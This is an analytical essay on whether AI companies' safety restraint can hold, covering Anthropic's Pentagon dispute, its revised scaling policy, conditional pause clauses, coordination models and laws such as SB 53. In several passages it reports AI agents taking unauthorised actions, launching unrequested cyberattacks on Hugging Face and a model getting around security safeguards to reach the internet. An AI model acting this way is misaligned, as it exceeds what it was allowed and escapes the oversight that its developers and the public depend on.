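Early in 2026 the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, objected to the company's usage policy, which bars customers from using Claude for mass surveillance or to develop weapons that don't require human oversight. Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February, according to The Greek Courier (2026). A defence official told Axios that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them, and we need them now" (quoted in TBPN Digest, 2026). In the terms of the bargaining example, the Pentagon had a poor outside option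 at that moment.

Anthropic refused the demands. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the government's decision in court. In October, Amodei still listed the company's stance in the dispute among the decisions that had hurt it commercially.

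Other customers seem to have approved. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after the refusal. That fits the idea of a race to the top, although downloading an app is easy and some people may just have been curious about a company in the news.

The dispute supports half of the view, that one company's restraint can hold. Anthropic kept its limits under heavy pressure from the Pentagon, which badly wanted its product. But the Pentagon could turn to other companies, and Anthropic's refusal alone couldn't restrict how it used their models. That would happen only if enough rivals insisted on the same limits.

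### How much six weeks costs

If Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead. CA23 expects the company to end up with less than a month of lead to use for safety, and in that case the same delay would put a rival in front. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reported. By that measure, a six-week delay now forgoes roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

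Other factors lower the cost of the delay. If smaller research projects recover a third of the lost time, for example, the delay shrinks to four weeks. Anthropic also has new models to sell in the meantime, so it won't lose revenue until the next generation arrives late. The delay will probably cost the company money, but not nearly enough to threaten it.

Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier decision. It had its Mythos models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, though, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.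 The delay gave defenders four months, but it evidently didn't stop a developer elsewhere from getting close soon afterwards. Recruits are also likely to put less pressure on companies that rarely compete with Anthropic for staff.

Amodei mentioned Mythos in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine reasons he doubted the company's intentions, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered by listing nine decisions that had helped safety at a commercial cost. He called the computing deals and the research spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

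Calvin's list points to a problem that listing sacrifices doesn't resolve, which is that Anthropic could keep every specific promise and still speed up AI development overall. This would happen if its spending on faster development had more effect than its delays. For example, a two-week wait after each model would do little to offset a doubling in the rate of progress.

Some critics suspect that Anthropic's restraint is mainly good business. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public. But the race to the top relies on restraint being good business, so a profit motive doesn't refute it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* raises an objection that is harder to answer, because the recruiting example also implies that practices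 that cost more than they bring in won't last.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) objects on moral grounds. So8res argues that if a company builds a technology it thinks could kill everyone, on the grounds that it will be more careful than its competitors, it takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. Amodei can reply that he has asked for laws and for coordination between companies. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

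### Whether rivals copied the steps

Embedded evaluators are the best example of one company's restraint spreading to others. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that within hours of Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will do the same", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". President Trump rejected the idea of pacing almost at once, but by the end of the month six companies had signed the White House accord, which called for outside evaluators.

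This happened too fast for recruits changing jobs to have caused it. More likely, both companies were alarmed by the same event. That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and Amodei urged every company to act as if it had happened to them. Altman's promise also required little of OpenAI on the day he made it. There will be stronger evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic if OpenAI's evaluators get the same access as Anthropic's and are as free to publish what they find.

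The order of the training pauses doesn't support the idea that other companies followed Anthropic's example. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity tests after its agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had already announced a pause. Lotz also reports an OpenAI delay in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Each company was reacting to its own incidents, so neither was necessarily copying the other.

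Staff may also have helped bring about the pauses by speaking up. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of an open letter calling for slower development. However, an employer has more reason to listen to employees who could easily find another job.

Anthropic's November delay is different because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. A matching delay by OpenAI would be much stronger evidence for the race to the top than these proposals, which would apply to everyone. It is too early to know whether any rival will copy the delay or the 14-day wait.

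### Whether Anthropic can change its mind

Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress by January. It can also drop the 14-day wait, which it calls experimental. Amodei says he hopes to formalise these steps over time, but for now they depend on the company choosing to keep them.

The evaluators don't remove this problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend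 on it financially or operationally, but friendships are harder to rule out.

After Gyges wrote, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November, which is some evidence that the ties haven't silenced the evaluators. Anthropic also couldn't easily expel them in secret. In the earlier formula, evaluators raise *q*, the chance that others notice a broken promise, so even a less patient company would keep its word. But evaluators can't make anyone care. The company still has to lose something when the news gets out, so enforcement still depends on recruits, customers and the press.

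The events of February 2026 complicate the race-to-the-top argument on that point. In the same week as the Pentagon meeting, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safety work fell too far behind, as Semafor reported. Claude reached the top of the App Store chart within days. Consumers apparently rewarded a refusal that was widely reported and easy to understand, without visibly punishing the company for dropping a more technical promise that might have mattered more.

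## The view that restraint holds only if rivals match it

The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 applied regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that keeping such a pledge could backfire, because a careful company that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. On this view, a company should make any promise to hold back conditional on its competitors being careful too. Adding that condition substantially changed Anthropic's own promise.

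### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous microbes. It put its models of the time at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level required its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training, delay releases or both whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to put those safeguards in place.

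The policy also said how a pause would start. Anthropic would test a model every three months and each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning well before the danger point. If a model triggered the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

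Anthropic's policy hardly depended on what rivals did. According to a footnote, other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous, because Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible.

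Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable feature and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

The exception later became much wider. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The exception appeared in a footnote on page 13, and GovAI points out that it made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle. The pledge that Anthropic dropped in 2026 was therefore already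 weaker than many people thought.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and publish a roadmap of safety goals, though it says the goals aren't hard commitments. It recommends much more for the industry, including security that could probably stop a hostile state from stealing the weights of the most capable models, but says it can't commit to meeting those recommendations alone.

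The promises to delay are now in an appendix about competitors and cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. The table compares these promises with the 2023 pledge in three situations.

| Anthropic's competitors | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close to a highly capable model | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
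| All those that are close have strong safety measures | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| One that is close is careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay |

A single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from a promise that holds only if all its close rivals match it. If five competitors are close and each independently has an 80 percent chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all five do is about 33 percent. Such a promise therefore gets weaker as more companies reach the frontier.

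The conditions also set a high standard of proof. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, or "strong evidence" that everyone who is close is careful. If it can't tell, neither promise applies. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement. Outside evaluators at rival companies could supply the missing evidence and so make Anthropic's own promise stronger.

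Under a third commitment, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so. This puts a limited version of the race to the top in writing.

GovAI describes the overall change as a reversal of the starting point. The old policy started with strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if rivals were careless. The new one starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind. The same evidence could in theory lead to the same decision under both policies, but when the evidence is unclear, the old policy favoured stopping and the new one favours carrying on.

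Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added that the company remains free to pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and Anthropic now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic called this a clarification. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

The July version, 3.4, changed the definition of a highly capable model, on which the main promises to delay depend. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is expected to, and automated research is a plausible cause. If automation speeds up research but other things slow it down by as much, the second test isn't met. Anthropic expects progress to continue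 at the same rate in that situation, though AI could still be doing much of the research.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main argument is about total risk. It writes in its policy that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

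In the leakage formula, this means that λ*m* is high, because much of the paused work moves to other developers, who do it less safely. That could well be true of a pause lasting years, but it is less convincing for a pause of a few weeks, when λ is probably lower. The policy contains no estimate of either number and doesn't distinguish between short and long pauses. The argument is therefore a better reason to drop an open-ended pledge than to drop every unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic could, for example, have kept a promise to pause for up to a month.

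In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons. First, the test results were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the US government had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped, so a warning from one company was unlikely to make everyone stop. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a company acting alone. The research organisation RAND says the highest of its security levels isn't currently achievable and will probably require help from national security agencies.

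As GovAI explains, a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a strong reason not to report that it has. A weaker promise may therefore produce more honest reports. But a legal penalty would create the same temptation, so the problem supports having someone other than the company judge the tests at least as much as it supports removing the consequences.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

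On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's initial public offering, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of trading on a reputation for safety while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories, who disagree about a great deal else, include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to develop faster. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, signed and promoted the statement, according to the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

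Anthropic published the new policy in February with a long explanation and said openly that it would no longer make some commitments unilaterally, so "quietly" isn't a fair description of the change. "Weakened" is fair, at least for future models, although GovAI notes that Anthropic didn't lower any of the safeguards it already had.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what people think it promised. The 2023 policy allowed the board to change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the change was within the rules. But a promise to pause is useful mainly if it holds when pausing becomes inconvenient. If the company can remove the promise then, others can't rely on it much. GovAI reports that some people lost trust for this reason, and says Anthropic did too little to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

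GovAI's authors were fairly critical of the change at first but became more positive. They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and honoured it, at the risk of falling behind, or kept it and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. The third choice, which they prefer, was to drop the pledge openly. They had never thought a real pause was likely. By the end of November, though, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models for safety reasons, as Eadicicco reported, under a policy that promised less than the 2023 one. This is some evidence that a company's written promises are a poor guide to what it will do, which may be more or less than it promised.

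The new commitments have the same weakness as the old ones, because the board can change them in the same way. GovAI also argues that if coordination is the real problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's safeguards, like Anthropic's, can depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

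The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. It doesn't require Google to make a public announcement or compare itself with a particular rival before deciding not to adopt a safeguard.

OpenAI's clause therefore gives outsiders more to check. It also sets a minimum, since OpenAI must stay more protective than the developer whose conduct set off the change. But if that developer releases a model with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own a good deal and still be more protective. A third company might then cite OpenAI's reduction to justify its own.

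Conditional promises can also fail without any company lowering its standards. Suppose two companies each promise to adopt an expensive safeguard once the other has it. Once both have it, neither wants to be the first to drop it, but if neither has it, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. For the safeguard to be adopted, one company has to go first or both have to start on the same day. Because matching often needs a first mover, the view that one company should set an example and the view that companies should match each other are less opposed than they look.

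### A model of companies that can sign a safety agreement

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2022) studies how an agreement between rivals could work. In its model, two companies race to develop a technology, and each can work safely or cut corners. Cutting corners is faster but may cause a disaster. Over time, companies copy the strategies of those that do better.

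In a simplified example of the problem, the first company to finish wins a prize worth 100, and companies that finish together share it. A company that cuts corners works 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 1.5 times as much to it because it arrives sooner. But that company also has a 50 percent chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. The table shows a company's expected payoff from each choice.

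| | If the other works safely | If the other cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Work safely | 50 | 0 |
| Cut corners | 75 | 37.5 |

Each company does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does. But if both cut corners, each gets 37.5 instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

In Han and colleagues' model, the result depends on the risk of disaster. When that risk is below about 33 percent, two companies that cut corners both do better than two that work safely. Above about 78 percent, safe companies do well enough for safety to spread without any help. An agreement is most useful between those levels, where both companies would gain from safety but competition pushes them away from it.

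In the model, companies choose whether to sign a binding agreement to work safely. If either refuses, neither has promised anything. If both sign, one may still cheat, and its partner or an institution then punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes also loses some of its own speed.

In the example, cheating on a partner that works safely is worth 75, and keeping the promise is worth 50. To remove the temptation, the punishment must cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 1, because at any higher speed the cheat still wins the whole prize and can expect more than 50. But suppose that punishing slows the partner from 1 to 0.9. A cheat slowed to 1 still finishes first, so the partner gets nothing and may not bother to punish. The partner has a good reason to punish only if it can slow the cheat to 0.9 or less, and so win or at least share the prize. An institution doesn't face this difficulty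 because it isn't in the race.

When the risk of disaster is higher, a lighter punishment is enough. At a 60 percent risk, slowing the cheat to 1.25 suffices, because winning the whole prize is then worth only 50 on average to the cheat.

Han and colleagues find that voluntary agreements backed by either kind of punishment lead to good outcomes in all the short races they consider. They compare this with punishing everyone who cuts corners, whether or not they signed. If the risk is only 20 percent, two companies that cut corners get 60 each in the example, so a rule that forces both to work safely leaves each with 10 less. With a voluntary agreement, they can decline to sign.

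That advantage is less attractive if a disaster also harms people outside the two companies. In the example, each company bears the whole loss when its own technology fails. If the public bears most of it, the companies may refuse an agreement that everyone else would want them to sign. The model also assumes that somebody can detect cheating and slow the cheater down. An AI company can't control a rival's data centre, but a chip supplier or a government has more power. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days in June 2026.

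### A pause that starts with one failed test

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a more practical arrangement in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. The developers then study the danger, put precautions in place, and resume work only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

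Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, kept its model off the market after a bad test result, and a rival soon began selling an equally capable one. Under coordinated pausing, the rival would have stopped related work too. Larkfield would have lost much less by reporting the result, so coordinated pausing also reduces the temptation to hide bad results.

However, a rival whose own model passed may think that Larkfield is just bad at safety, and resent having to stop. It may also be tempted to define "related work" very narrowly. Much would depend on whether the companies had agreed beforehand which tests count and what work each failure would stop.

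Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ mainly in who makes the companies pause. In the first, developers pause voluntarily and face only public pressure if they don't. In the second, they agree with each other to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to run tests and to pause if a model fails. The shared auditor probably best fits the view that restraint depends on rivals matching it, since it can tell each company what the others are doing without revealing their technical secrets.

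### Attempts to get companies to move together in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown in the most advanced AI development would "likely be a good thing", according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*. Blogshop's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* reports its conditions: several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. Those conditions follow from the argument in Anthropic's policy, but they also meant the call required nothing of Anthropic until many others agreed.

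The next month, more than 1,200 employees at several companies took up the idea and signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Support was uneven, since almost half the names on an early list came from Anthropic, which is far smaller than Google or Meta.

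The statement came soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman said in a podcast that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said companies had to coordinate to survive it. By the summer, people at competing companies were saying in public that they would like to slow down together. The two companies in the example above are in the same position. Both prefer 50 to 37.5, but agreeing about the problem doesn't by itself stop either from cutting corners.

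In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and proposed two further steps. In the first, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The second would bring in authoritarian governments as far as possible. Starting with evaluators makes sense for a matched commitment, since companies can't respond to each other's behaviour until somebody can check it.

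Parekh reports that by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly said yes, and he also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as a supporter. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had come out against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use for training, so it has a commercial reason to object. But none of the endorsements amounted to a matched commitment, which would have had to specify what each company would slow down, when it would start, which rivals had to join and what would release it from the promise.

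The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September agreed to a common text with four layers of controls and auditing. The accord has no penalty for a company that signs and then does nothing. President Trump described it as "morally binding", which suggests that such a company would mostly damage its reputation.

Nvidia signed the accord less than three weeks after Huang had argued against slowing down, most likely because companies can install controls and submit to audits without slowing their training of models. No Chinese developer signed. The accord could still be a useful first step, since common audits would help companies judge whether their rivals are careful, which Anthropic's appendix requires it to know. But it is much less than the joint stop that Anthropic described in June.

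On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a common limit on how intelligent AI systems may become. Such a limit would treat the companies more equally than a pause by one of them, but Anthropic's repeated attempts to describe a highly capable model suggest that it would be difficult to define. The simplest way to match Anthropic's delay would have been for OpenAI to delay its own next model, but OpenAI didn't offer to do so.

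### Whether a joint slowdown would be an illegal cartel

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts generally treat a plain agreement among rivals to limit output as illegal without considering its effects. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers whose rules stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it couldn't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to train more slowly would be making a similar argument. Agreements to use common testing methods or share information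 about dangerous behaviour would be legally safer, because courts usually weigh the benefits of agreements like those. The forms of cooperation that most reduce the pressure to race are also the most likely to be illegal.

Critics see a request for an exemption as self-serving. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

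The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown and a cartel could look similar from outside. In both, companies would spend less on new models, sell their existing ones for longer and perhaps charge more for them. A slowdown that included everybody would also tend to preserve the leader's position, while one that left out a capable rival would tend to weaken it, as in the earlier example where the leader lost by joining. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in a complete slowdown as well as a safety argument for it, and outsiders can't tell from its support which matters more to the company.

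The terms of an agreement would be better evidence. A safety agreement could restrict only the training that creates the danger, without fixing prices or sharing out customers. It could let smaller developers keep training below the restricted level, and it could end when independent evaluators are satisfied. A government could approve it in advance and withdraw approval later. If the companies wanted an exemption without such supervision, the critics would have a much stronger case.

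David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, raised a simpler objection by challenging the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Antitrust law doesn't prevent this, since it restricts agreements between companies and leaves each free to train its own models more slowly. If Amodei and Altman both think development is too fast, each can slow down his own company now.

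People who think restraint holds only if rivals match it can reply that a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden and may achieve little. That is a convincing argument against a long pause, but it doesn't justify refusing every smaller step. Anthropic's November delay partly meets Sacks's challenge and weakens the claim that companies can do nothing until their rivals agree. Companies could take turns announcing short delays and watching whether the others respond. They would have to be careful, because a court might treat a series of public signals as evidence of a secret agreement.

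### How long democracies could slow down

Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down "absolutely correct". His plan for pacing therefore limits any slowdown by democracies to the size of their lead.

By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Suppose the lead is nine months and Chinese developers keep their current pace. The lead would last nine months if American companies stopped completely, and eighteen if they slowed to half speed. Either way, they would gain nine months compared with continuing at full speed.

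The calculation would be more favourable if Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, since slowing the leaders would then slow the followers too. It would be less favourable if American researchers or chips moved to China during the slowdown. Amodei says that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He puts the American lead at six months to a year, so it would provide one extra year at most, and getting two would require China to slow down as well.

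## The view that only law and control of inputs can make restraint hold

American companies can't bind Chinese ones by making promises to each other, so any slowdown that includes China needs governments. Some people think governments are needed long before China is involved. They argue that a promise hardly restrains a company that can rewrite it, and that persuading rivals to make the same promise doesn't fix this, because they can rewrite theirs too. They think restraint will last only if somebody outside the companies can punish breaches and stop people, weights and chips from moving to a developer who never promised anything.

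In the earlier formula, keeping the promise was worth 3 a round, breaking it was worth 5 once, and a company with an outside option of 2.8 kept its word only if δ was at least 0.91. A fine of 1 for breaking the promise lowers that threshold to 0.83. A fine of 2 cancels the immediate gain, so even a very impatient company keeps its word. But if regulators catch only one breach in ten, the fine has to be 20 to have the same effect.

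Karpf applies this reasoning to embedded evaluators. Banks accept the supervisors in Amodei's comparison because the law requires it and they would face enormous fines if they refused. Karpf also expects pay to be a problem, because evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

Fines do not reduce leakage, because a foreign developer has not broken any promise. So people who hold this view usually want to control the inputs too, especially advanced chips.

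### Why rivals might race towards a disaster they can all foresee

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical version of the argument. Two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the reasoning also applies to companies. The AGI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first, and deploying it costs *I*. It is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, the disaster costs each rival *D*, whoever caused it. When the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

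first to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a company compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is larger than *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and the AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe. Going first is worth −20 and going second is worth −100, so a company goes first even though it expects a loss. If *D* were 10,000, the payoffs would be −920 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 80. Tan calls the cases in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as *D* rises.

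A company that trusts itself more than its rival has a stronger reason to race. If it thinks the rival's AGI would have only an 80 percent chance of being safe, going second is worth −200, and the advantage of going first rises from 80 to 180. Tan gives Amodei and Musk as examples of people who justify racing this way.

Tan's main remedy is a liability that falls only on the company that deploys. The other company doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel. In a winner-takes-all race, the liability has to satisfy

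*D*<sub>private</sub> ≥ 2*D*.

The company's liability must be at least twice each rival's loss from the disaster. The factor of two arises because the company's own loss no longer affects its decision, so the liability has to cover both that loss and the rival's. In the example, a liability of just over 800 would make the company wait when the AGI is worth 100. But deployment leaves the two rivals worse off overall whenever the AGI is worth less than 233, and deterring a company at every value below that takes a liability of 2,000. If a disaster also harms people outside the two companies, even 2,000 is too low.

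Nobody could collect the money after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore wants companies to hand over collateral before they deploy, and to lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because the loss would be certain, the sum could be smaller. Losing 200 for sure deters a company as much as a one-in-ten chance of losing 2,000. Tan admits that no company or country could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the rule mainly for disasters that people would survive. Even then, a company might give up its collateral to win total dominance, so Tan also proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize, which in the example would have to be about 48 percent.

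This argument assumes that if one company waits, its rival deploys. If both waited in the first example, each would get 0 instead of −20, so a company that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. A matched commitment could then work if each could check on the other. Tan discusses a RAND model in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of going first, but argues that the model describes the time before a race has begun.

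Trust helps less when the disaster is smaller. If *D* is 500, a company gains 30 by deploying even if its rival would wait forever, but the two together lose 20. The case for legal liability is therefore strongest when a company's own share of the harm is too small to deter it, which is probably usually true of accidents short of global ruin.

Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", won't slow the race unless it leads to new rules. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 partly tested this prediction. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and several companies endorsed outside evaluators, which is more than Tan's model predicts, but no company left the race.

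### How existing law treats a company's own promises

Several laws already allow penalties for a company that breaks a safety promise. The maximum penalties vary considerably, and all of these laws leave the company some freedom to change the promise.

| Law | Who can act | Largest penalty | Can the company rewrite its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
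| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Yes, on similar terms |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but the Act's own duties still apply |
| US laws on deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and some customers | Varies: $2,500 per violation in California, $10,000 in Florida | Yes, for the future |
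| US securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | No fixed total, since damages depend on investors' losses | Yes, if it doesn't mislead investors |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and bars misleading statements about compliance. Each framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and the state checks what they claim.

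SB 53 makes a company's promise legally binding only while the promise remains in the company's framework. If Larkfield, the invented company, released its model after seven volunteers had succeeded, it would break the law. It could instead raise its limit from five volunteers to ten, publish a justification and then release the model. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. A promise that appears only in Anthropic's RSP, and not in its separate statutory documents, may not be enforceable under SB 53.

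The penalty is also small for companies of this size. A company with $10 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million in less than an hour. A fine that low can matter mainly by drawing attention to the breach, so enforcement again depends on reputation.

The first accusation came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required, according to Fortune. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the group couldn't take its complaint to court. The state later concluded that an attack on Hugging Face fell below the law's threshold for reporting an incident, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin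 Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho that passing the narrower law instead had been a mistake.

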